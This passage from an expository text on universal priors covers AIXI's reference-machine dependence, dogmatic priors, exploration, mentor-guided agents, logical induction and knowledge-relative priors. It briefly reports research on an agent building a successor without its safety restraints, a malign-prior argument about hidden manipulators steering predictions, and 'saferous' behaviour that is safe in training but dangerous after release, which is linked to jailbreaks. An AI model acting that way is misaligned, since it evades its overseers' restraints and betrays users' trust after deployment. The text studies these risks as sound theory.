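which is more than 0.5, so AIXI pulls the right lever. Now suppose instead that pulling a bad lever ends all rewards forever. The value of trying is then only 0.1, so AIXI pulls the left lever at every step. It never learns anything about the right one. After a million steps it still gives the good case a probability of 0.1, even if the right lever is in fact good.

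Given its beliefs, AIXI is right to be careful. Anyone who thought a lever was 90% likely to be fatal would leave it alone. But if the 90% came from the choice of reference machine, no evidence supported it, and the agent's caution keeps it from gathering evidence that could correct the estimate.

A policy is a rule that selects an action after every possible history. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value with probability 1. This result resembles the convergence theorem for prediction, but it covers only the policy that AIXI follows. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Laurent Orseau traced this new difficulty to agents being active while predictors are passive, and proved that AIXI can be suboptimal.

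### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed how bad this can get with an environment that can be built around any computable policy π, however foolish. The environment behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the environment gives no reward from then on, a state they call "hell".

The new prior gives this threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Like the grue machine's prior, it is still universal. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

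Let ε be 0.01, and let π be "always pull the left lever". The left lever pays 0.1 each time, and AIXI expects this to continue. The odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the threat:

| | Probability | Value of staying with the left lever | Value of trying the right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatening environment | 100/101 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The ordinary mixture | 1/101 | 0.1 | at most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.1 | at most 0.0099 |

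AIXI therefore keeps pulling the left lever. It would do so even if it had learned from a reliable manual that the right lever always gives a reward of 1, because the manual affects only the second row, where the value is already at its maximum. In general, AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value under the ordinary mixture is above ε.

As long as the agent follows π, the threatening environment copies the ordinary mixture, so both give every percept the same probability and no evidence weakens the threat. After a million steps, the odds are still 100 to 1. A single pull of the right lever that gave any reward would refute the threat.

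With the dogmatic prior, AIXI makes the decisive observation only if it chooses to, and it expects that choice to be disastrous. A predictor using the grue machine receives the decisive observation on a fixed date, whatever it believes.

A participant in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* described an AIXI that only prints "I am stupid". Its owners could try to change this by withholding rewards until the agent expected less than ε reward and so had little to lose by stopping. But if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward might keep the agent printing.

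Requiring a short translation between machines does not exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter estimate that the bad machine needs about −log₂ ε extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, or about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. To run the bad machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a fixed amount of code plus a description of π and ε, and the policy "always pull the left lever" has a very short description. A difference of 7 bits adds at most 7 bits to a predictor's total log loss, but it can reduce the reward of the agent with the two levers by 0.9 at every step.

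Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, and several participants in the forum discussion expected that an ordinary programming language would avoid the problem. This seems plausible. The opposite of a threat is a promise that any departure from π brings a reward of 1 forever. On an ordinary machine, the programs for the two should be about equally long, so there is no obvious reason for the threat to carry more weight. But nobody in the discussion had a proof, and Müller's attempt to define a natural machine failed.

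### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's second example applies to an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. Before running an ordinary program, the new machine reads m random bits and uses them as a key. If the third bit is 1, for instance, the machine switches the agent's third action to the other one before passing it to the environment.

The environment then receives a random series of actions, whatever the agent does. The agent can't work out the key as it acts, because each bit applies to only one step. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

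This machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, so requiring short translations would exclude it if m is large. It also has to match the agent's lifetime, since the result no longer holds if the agent starts to care about later steps and the machine stays the same. The dogmatic prior has neither limitation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, the Gödel prior, which stops a computable variant of AIXI called AIXItl from taking any action.

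### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. For any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. For example, in a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy might get only every third bit right. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

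The result also affects a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measured it by a policy's average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + w₃V₃(π) + …,

where wᵢ is the weight of environment i and Vᵢ(π) is the value of π in it. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. If the machines differ, it can do very badly. Suppose that AIXI's first action on an ordinary machine is to pull the left lever. Take a simple environment that pays nothing forever if the first action is "left" and 1 forever if it is anything else, and choose a machine for the test that gives this environment a weight of 0.99. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action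 scores at least 0.99.

We can also keep the test fixed and change the agent. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy scores close to the minimum on the ordinary test. And we can choose a machine for which doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like.

Even on a fixed machine, a high score doesn't require general intelligence. If γ is 0.99, rewards after the first thousand steps make up less than 0.005% of the total value. A finite table listing AIXI's choices for every possible history of a thousand steps would therefore score almost as high as AIXI.

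Theorists had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. For example, a policy that does better than "do nothing" in some environment must act at some point. Another computable environment produces the same history up to that first action, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as "do nothing" in every environment. A similar environment exists for any policy and any rival, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that never acts.

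*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as optimal in the limited sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. It also presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal measure of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound. Both claims are correct once someone has chosen a machine, but they also hold for the dogmatic AIXI, which has the highest expected reward under its own prior. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard but call it a relative theory, just as Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language.

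### Forcing the agent to explore

An obvious remedy is to make the agent try actions that look suboptimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this. Its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, propose an agent called AIQI. While AIXI predicts how the environment will respond and plans accordingly, AIQI predicts its own future rewards directly from its history and the action it is considering. It usually takes the action for which it predicts the most reward, but with a fixed small probability it explores by picking an action at random.

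Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance, if its settings suit that margin. No deterministic policy, AIXI included, can achieve this for margins below 1/4. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee show that it can be met with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device.

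Like Solomonoff's convergence theorem, these results require only that each relevant hypothesis have some positive weight, so the choice of machine matters less and less in the long run. But the agent may not survive that long. Suppose one of ten actions is fatal, and an agent picks an action at random 1% of the time. It then takes the fatal action with probability at least 1/1,000 at each step, so its chance of surviving is at most 37% over a thousand steps and below 1% over five thousand.

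Such a death isn't a failure by the standard used in the theorems, which compares the agent's future rewards with the best it could still obtain. In a state where no action brings any reward, every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it assigns a very high probability to an extremely bad result. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a stronger result, that an agent sure to learn an optimal policy in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

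Traps are not a problem in environments where the agent can always recover. In an ergodic Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit for this class of environments if the agent plans further and further ahead. A participant in the forum discussion noted that Google's Atari-playing program starts a new game whenever it loses, but that a general agent acting in the physical world has no such protection. The optimality result depends on a substantial assumption about the world, that every mistake is reversible.

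### Learning from mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent leaves exploration to one or more mentors, such as human operators, who know how to act safely. At random times it hands control to a mentor for a while and learns from what happens. It also hands over control whenever its own expected value falls below a threshold.

They make the agent avoid anything new. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once it has come to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and much to lose. The dogmatic prior deters the agent in a similar way, but here the mentors provide the experience that the agent would otherwise avoid.

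They prove that, over time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. The bound on its total squared shortfall includes ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. If a change of machine divides this weight by 128, the logarithm grows by only about 4.9. The bound multiplies the logarithm by a factor that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the effect on the average shortfall disappears in the long run. Mentors thus restore something like the invariance that AIXI lacks, although the result compares the agent with its mentors rather than with the best possible policy.

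The long run can take a very long time to arrive. In Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule, the agent calls on a mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps at a time. If γ is 0.99, a mentor still controls the agent about 70% of the time near the millionth step.

The safety guarantee depends more strongly on the machine. The agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of catastrophe, provided that L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length of the shortest program that recognises the catastrophe and C is a constant. If that program is 20 bits longer on another machine, L has to be about a million times larger. A larger L weakens the guarantee that the agent will perform well. The agent also can't distinguish good new actions from bad ones, so it may avoid useful actions that no mentor would take. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without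 the same restraints.

AIXI's prior is missing some probability because some hypotheses stop producing percepts at some point, and theorists must decide what value the agent should give the missing part. They have often read it as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read it as complete ignorance about what comes next. Suppose an action brings a reward of 0.8 with probability 7/8, and the other 1/8 is missing. If the missing part counts as zero reward, the expected reward is 0.7. If rewards could be as low as −1 and the agent assumes the worst, it is 0.575. The amount of missing probability depends on the reference machine, so the machine also affects how cautious such an agent will be.

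### A training period

In the forum discussion, one participant proposed a "pure learning" phase, in which operators would override the agent's choices and make it try many different things before it acts freely. One forced pull of the right lever would refute the threat in the example above. The participant argued that all universal priors should lead to the same result given enough time, although an absurd prior would take extremely long.

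Another participant asked how the operators would know when to stop training. An agent might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no reasonable training period would test this. Leike and Hutter's construction leads to the same difficulty. For a training period of any length, there is a universal machine whose threat applies only to actions taken afterwards, so nothing that happens during training is evidence against that threat.

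The objector concluded that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior and insufficient with a bad one. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could decide between them would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is, so no fixed rate of exploration can be right for every prior. The proposer replied that a learning phase could still help an agent that starts from a reasonable prior but has not yet had time to work out its consequences. This more modest role leaves the designers to choose a reasonable prior.

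### Reasoners inside the prior

A universal prior may also contain harmful hypotheses that nobody put there. Paul Christiano argued this in 2016, and Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some short programs simulate whole universes, in which intelligent beings might evolve. If these beings guessed that someone elsewhere was using a universal prior to make decisions, they could make part of their universe match that person's data until an important moment, then change it to suit their own aims. The reference machine determines how much weight their universe gets, so Xu expects them to concentrate on users whose machine gives their universe a short program, and guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine. Michael Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the beings could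 not know which part of their universe the machine reads as its output. Christiano answers that they could try many likely places at once, and that the honest hypothesis must also specify one particular camera on Earth. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), a former sceptic finds no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions that the beings' universe would have to meet, and guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. Whether it is malign depends on how many bits shorter or longer the manipulative program is than the honest one, and this difference can change with the reference machine.

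## Logical induction, an ideal reasoner about mathematics

Known methods would take far too long to calculate the decimal digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Most people would say it has a 1/10 probability of being 7, although the definition of π already determines the digit.

The figure of 1/10 expresses logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things one already accepts. Thinking longer can remove this doubt without any new observation. The figure is not a logical probability in Keynes's or Carnap's sense. The definition of π settles every digit, so the logical probability of a 7, given that definition, is either 0 or 1.

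Carnap's and Solomonoff's reasoners have no such doubt. Carnap's reasoner finds the weight of a sentence by adding up the weights of the state-descriptions in which the sentence is true, so it must already know which ones those are. Solomonoff's prior M depends on what every program eventually prints, including programs that would run for longer than the age of the universe.

Even coherence, the subjectivists' only demand, rules out logical uncertainty. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016), the probability axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies every mathematical truth, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The betting argument for coherence has the same consequence. Suppose instead that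 the digit is a 3. Someone who pays 10 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it is a 7 is then certain to lose, and a bookmaker who knew the digit could sell them that ticket. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

### Priors over sentences

In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined coherent probabilities for the sentences of a formal language that contains "every" and "some". He also proposed that the probability of "every number has property F" should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it.

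Mercier and colleagues prove that in arithmetic only one coherent assignment satisfies Gaifman's condition, the one that gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one 0. Calculation settles any equation between particular numbers, so these sentences start with probability 0 or 1. The condition then forces the same values on sentences with one "every" or "some", then on sentences with two, and so on.

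Without Gaifman's condition, other probability assignments are possible. Mercier and colleagues describe a procedure that goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It accepts each sentence unless the theory and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Averaging the results of several such procedures gives probabilities between 0 and 1. But if the theory settles neither A nor its negation, a single procedure may accept whichever comes first, so the result depends on how someone chose to order the sentences.

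Abram Demski's 2012 prior draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the resulting theory. This applies Solomonoff's idea to sentences, and it makes probabilities depend on the choice of language again. Suppose two incompatible sentences, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", take 10 and 20 bits to write, and each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a sentence. The green sentence is then 1,024 times as likely to be drawn before the grue one. If someone introduces a five-bit abbreviation for the grue sentence, that sentence becomes about 32 times as likely to be drawn first, even though the abbreviation proves nothing new about emeralds.

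In 2013 Hutter and three colleagues defined a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition and avoids certainty about sentences that logic leaves open. Later, Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bookmaker used in the argument for coherence but limited the bookmaker's computing power. Their reasoner publishes a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 1/10. Meanwhile, a deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, slowly adds theorems to a list.

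A trader is a program that takes the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

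Suppose the market charges 30 cents for a share in "the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7" for every n. A trader could sell a share in one such sentence, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then repeat with another. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader takes in 30 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average, so its profits grow forever. A logical inductor therefore can't keep charging 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out positions where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten.

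They also construct a logical inductor for any deductive process:

1. List all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that runs over its limit. Trader k starts trading on day k.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any trade that could cost a copy more than its budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b). The copies can lose at most $2 between them after weighting, so if any one of them could exploit the market, the combination could too.
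4. On each day n, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences are true. Its total gain then stays below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

Such prices exist because the rules require trades to change continuously with prices. Suppose we raise the price of everything the combined trader buys and lower the price of everything it sells. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The program searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

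Continuity also deals with sentences such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, it would profit at any price. When trades vary continuously, there is a price close to 50 cents at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

### What holds in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the properties of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any market without them. For example, if the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must converge. The limiting prices are coherent probabilities, assigning 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes.

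The probability of a sentence that the theory leaves undecided never converges to 0 or 1. A trader could spend 50 cents on shares in such a sentence when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If the price fell to zero, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares in a sentence that might still be true, so its possible gains would have no limit. The limiting probability of an undecided sentence is at least C × 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. Changing the reference machine changes only C.

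Theorems can also have high prices before they are proved. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't prove that theorem until much later.

A logical inductor can also learn from observations. We can add symbols that the theory doesn't constrain to the language, and let them stand for a string of bits that record observations, such as the colours of emeralds. The limiting probabilities of these strings dominate M, Solomonoff's universal prior. M does not dominate them, because the limit gives positive probability to the set of strings that encode complete, consistent extensions of arithmetic, while M gives that set probability zero. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's diagonal argument, because the limit, unlike the daily prices, is not computable.

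Gaifman's condition fails, however. For any computable, fast-growing function f, the price on day n of "no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic" approaches $1. But "no proof of any length derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic" is undecided if arithmetic is consistent, so its price stays below $1 by a fixed amount. Carnap's c* has a more extreme version of this gap, since it gives probability zero to laws about an infinite universe.

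### Changing the language and the colours

The daily prices depend on the formal language and on the order in which theorems arrive, traders are listed and the program tries out prices. For the algorithm above, we can calculate how a trader's place in the list affects the limit on its gains. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 between them, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If trader 20 has a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. At 20 cents per mispriced digit, the trader would need more than 30 million sentences to earn that much. If it reinvested its winnings as well as possible, it would need only about 135 settled bets. Moving the trader from place 20 to place 40 multiplies the limit by about a million, and 20 extra bits of program length reduce a hypothesis's weight in the universal prior by the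 same factor.

Whether a market is a logical inductor depends much less on language than these particular prices do. If an efficient program can translate between two languages, then translating a logical inductor's prices from one into the other gives another logical inductor. This is because a trader that exploited the new prices could translate its trades and exploit the old ones. *What are universal inductors again* explains how a single inductor over bit strings can serve any theory. We choose an efficient code that matches bits with sentences, then condition on the bits that stand for proven theorems. *A measure theoretic generalization of logical induction* defines the market on a general space of possibilities instead of on sentences, though it ignores limits on computation.

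But swapping green and blue from emerald 101 onwards is also an efficient translation. So every logical inductor that favours green has a matching one that favours grue.

A logical inductor can still prefer grue after unlimited time to think. We can add to the combination one more trader, with no budget limit, that buys a sentence when its price is below some target and sells when it is above. If the price stayed away from the target, this trader's possible gains would grow without limit, which the fourth step prevents. If the theory leaves the sentence undecided, the target can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and the result is still a logical inductor. We can also set several targets at once, such as limiting probabilities of 0.9 that the first hundred emeralds are green and the next is blue, 0.001 that all 101 are green, and 0.099 that something else happens. After a hundred green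 emeralds, the probability that the next one is blue is then 0.9/0.901, or about 0.999.

The prices on any particular day can be even worse. By the theorem on closure under finite perturbations, a logical inductor remains one even if we change all its prices on any finite number of days. For example, we could set every price on day 23 to zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". Such changes don't allow unlimited gains, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days.

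This goes further than the universal prior's dependence on the reference machine. Changing the machine can spoil any single prediction, but it alters the total log loss by at most a constant. The definition of a logical inductor imposes no requirement on the first million days. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed does satisfy limits such as the $6.3 million above, but these come from its list of traders, not the definition.

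### What unexploitability achieves

Coherence is too strict a standard for a limited reasoner because it requires certainty about the digits of π. It is also too weak to guarantee learning, since it allows a prior on which every head makes tails more likely on the next toss. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no efficient trader be able to exploit the reasoner's probabilities. A reasoner can meet this condition without being certain of every digit of π, but it must eventually learn any pattern from which such a trader could profit without limit. They derive coherence in the limit and many other properties from this condition alone, without first choosing the right prior over sentences.

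Logical induction does not provide what Keynes wanted. If someone assigns probability 0.9 today to the claim that the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, the definition gives no grounds for calling this a mistake, because it allows any probability on any single day. All logical inductors for the same theory eventually agree on this digit, since the theory settles it, but they need not agree on sentences the theory leaves undecided.

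Solomonoff's defenders can say more about agreement, because any two universal priors dominate each other. *Universal inductors* leaves open whether the limits of two inductors over strings of bits must also dominate each other. If they must, logical induction would have something like the invariance theorem.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The paper raises this question for programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other. A search with a time limit either finds a proof or doesn't, and gives no probability. A logical inductor would supply one, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It finds its probabilities by brute force and has no way to focus on the sentences that matter for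 a decision.

Mercier and colleagues would still like a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest allowing "impossible worlds", which may contain contradictions. Logical inductors already do something similar, since the assignments used to value a trader's shares may conflict with theorems that nobody has proved yet. But Mercier and colleagues also call probabilities that are computable only in the limit "wholly unsatisfying", and a logical inductor's limiting prices are of this kind. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay above 90 cents, 99 cents and so on. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do for a theory that includes arithmetic.

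## Universal priors relative to what a reasoner already knows

Nobody has found a universal machine that everyone has reason to prefer, and some theorists have stopped looking for one. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland accept that simplicity depends on the language of description and propose measuring program length on a machine that has access to everything the reasoner already knows. Reasoners with different knowledge therefore have different priors. Nathan Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* spreads an initial weight over all universal machines and adjusts it in response to data.

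### No free lunch

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland start from machine learning's "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learner beats chance on unseen cases if we average over all possible problems.

Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we have seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them map 0 to each possible value. A reasoner who starts with all functions equally probable therefore learns nothing about the value at 0, just as drawing balls from Keynes's urn revealed nothing about the unseen ones.

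Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which turns 0 into 0. But another function also fits:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

The product is zero at all three observed numbers, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there, but it turns 0 into 9.

Learning theorists recommend choosing from a small class of functions, because a small class is less likely to contain one that fits by luck. There are only 361 straight lines of the form ax + b, compared with 130,321 functions once we allow x² and x³ terms. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, which we get by adding x³ − 4x² to every straight line.

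Shifts of this kind leave the usual measures of a class's size unchanged. For yes-or-no questions, the corresponding shift reverses the answers on a set of inputs that we choose. If we choose the emeralds not examined before t, "green" becomes "grue". A theory based only on the size of a class therefore gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", or the reverse.

Past experience also cannot be the ultimate source of the preference. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland point out that a list of problems already solved is a set of data, and the next problem is an unseen case. They illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. The creatures receive one number each day, and only those that give the right answer survive. If all functions are equally common at first and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, only one survivor in 19 will give the right answer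 on the fourth day. The survivors do better than chance only if the first population was already biased in the right direction, so Quine's appeal to natural selection cannot be the ultimate answer either.

### Accessible methods

The proposed solution comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who compares a prediction method only with methods that people could actually use. A method with next year's sporting results written into it would beat all others, but nobody can write it today, so another method is not flawed for doing worse.

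How accessible something is depends on what one already has. To pass on *Hamlet*, we could send the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader has memorised it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland measure inaccessibility by the length of the shortest such pointer, and call all the information a reasoner has its "information vantage point". By this measure f₁ is a better guess than f₂. We could easily have written a rule that settles on f₁ after one observation, but a rule that settled on f₂ before the third observation would need equivalent information built in.

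To make this precise, they give a universal machine U a second input that holds stored information q, such as a snapshot of the internet. Coin tosses still supply the program, which can look things up in q. The prior M_q(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. If a 30-bit program can fetch a text from q and print it, M_q gives that text a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰, however long the text is.

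Their main theorem compares M_q with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code, and let M_qp be the prior we get by adding p to the store. The information that p adds about the data x is

I(p, x) = log₂ (M_qp(x) / M_q(x)),

the number of bits by which the total log loss would fall if we had the rival's code. The theorem states that

loss of M_q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p, x) + c,

where the constant c depends only on U.

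With p in the store, a fixed number of bits is enough to find and run the rival's code, so the loss of M_qp exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. By definition, the loss of M_q exceeds that of M_qp by exactly I(p, x). Adding the two differences proves that the loss of M_q exceeds the rival's by at most I(p, x) plus a constant.

For example, suppose the data are 1,000 random bits and the rival's code contains them all. The rival beats M_q by about 1,000 bits, and its code adds about 1,000 bits of information about the data. Now suppose the rival's code is a million bits long but almost none of it bears on the data. The older bound, based on the length of the rival's program, allows M_q to fall a million bits behind, while the new bound allows it to fall behind only by the few bits that bear on the data.

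A further theorem limits how anyone could obtain a better rival. If a designer who has only q writes an r-bit program that generates predictors, perhaps at random, the expected information those predictors add about the data is at most r bits plus a constant. A much better predictor must therefore come from someone who knows something not in q, or from extraordinary luck.

To apply this to real designers, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland assume that physical processes, including human thought, are computable. But the bound holds for every sequence of data, whatever produced it. They consider this stronger than a guarantee that depends on the source's complexity, because a reasoner's knowledge limits which rivals are available to it but not what data the world can produce. Sterkenburg compares such optimality claims with Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction may fail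 but will succeed if any method does.

The theorem covers only log loss. If a predictor must output 0 or 1 and is scored by its mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M_q gets every bit wrong. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, although neither rule adds more than a constant amount of information about it. Over 1,000 bits, M_q makes at least 500 more mistakes than the better of these two rules. The sequence is artificial, since no program can compute it.

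M_q is not accessible either, because no program can compute its predictions. The theorem gives a level of performance that accessible methods cannot exceed by much, but it doesn't give a reasoner a usable method.

### A reasoner whose library favours grue

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland say that we can settle which language to use by giving the machine access to all known languages. Someone who prefers a certain programming language can store an interpreter for it where the machine can read it, and each program in that language then needs only a short pointer to the interpreter. People would still have to agree on the basic machine U.

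As they note, we could build a finite store into the machine itself. The result is an ordinary universal machine, and M_q is its universal prior. So the proposal recommends a particular reference machine, the one that contains what you know, rather than a new kind of prior. Anything true of all reference machines is also true of this one.

As before, t falls just after the hundredth emerald, 0 stands for green and 1 for blue. People who have always sorted stones into grue and bleen could have a library program that prints a hundred zeros and then ones, which they can run with a 5-bit instruction. Printing zeros forever would take them 15 bits. Both programs begin with a hundred zeros, so after a hundred green emeralds the odds are still 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of grue.

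A bad library can do only limited harm. A program can ignore the library, so stored information never makes anything much harder to describe. If a 15-bit program can ignore the library and print zeros forever, the odds on blue cannot exceed 32,767 to 1, whatever the library contains. With a 3-bit program, the limit is 7 to 1. An agreed machine on which ordinary regularities have very short programs would therefore protect its users fairly well against bad libraries.

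But then grue's low prior weight depends on the choice of U, and people who grew up with grue might have chosen a different machine. If we swap 0 and 1 in all of U's outputs after the hundredth symbol, the main theorem still holds with exactly the same constant, so it gives no reason to prefer U to the altered machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland suggest choosing a machine that is accessible from physics. That might exclude the altered machine, but only by relying on evidence.

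A reasoner must also choose whether to put past observations in the store or conditionalize on them as data, and this choice can greatly change its predictions. Suppose the first n emeralds are green. If the reasoner conditionalizes on them, the probability that the next one is blue tends to zero as n grows. If it stores them and starts predicting afresh, this probability stays above some fixed positive number for every n, because many programs ignore the store. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task, but the extra losses these guarantees allow add up over many tasks.

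Accessibility explains why the grue speakers expect blue at emerald 101, but neither it nor the theorem gives any reason to think that they are right. "Expect green" and "expect blue" are both accessible rules for them, at 15 bits and 5 bits respectively. The theorem guarantees that M_q will end up only a few bits behind whichever rule turns out to be right, so expecting blue will add little to their log loss in the long run. Anyone who wanted to say that they have misread their evidence would need something more, as with Carnap's relativity to a linguistic framework.

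A defender could reply that people have to start from what they know. This is a fair answer to someone who demands a prior without assumptions, but a defender who gives it must accept that two people with the same evidence and different libraries need not agree about the next emerald.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland do not claim to have removed the ambiguity behind grue, and they give an example of it from AI safety. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training but not after its release. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every example that trains the system to be safe also trains it to be saferous. They think most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) work by introducing such a condition. They leave a more rigorous treatment to future work.

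### Letting data choose the machine

Young's method treats the choice of machine as one more thing to learn. It starts with a hyperprior, which is a prior over universal machines, and then looks at a dataset of separate strings, such as a collection of documents. Each machine's weight is multiplied by the probability that its universal prior gives to every string in turn:

new weight of U = old weight of U × P_U(x₁) × P_U(x₂) × …

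Young restores exchangeability for whole strings, because their order makes no difference, but the order of symbols within each string still matters.

If one machine's prior generated the strings and had an initial weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, the method's total loss exceeds that prior's by at most 2,000 bits, which over a million strings averages at most 0.002 bits per string. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* presents the method as an ideal for systems that train on a dataset and then predict new sequences. The updated weights define another universal prior, so training amounts to moving to a reference machine that suits the data better.

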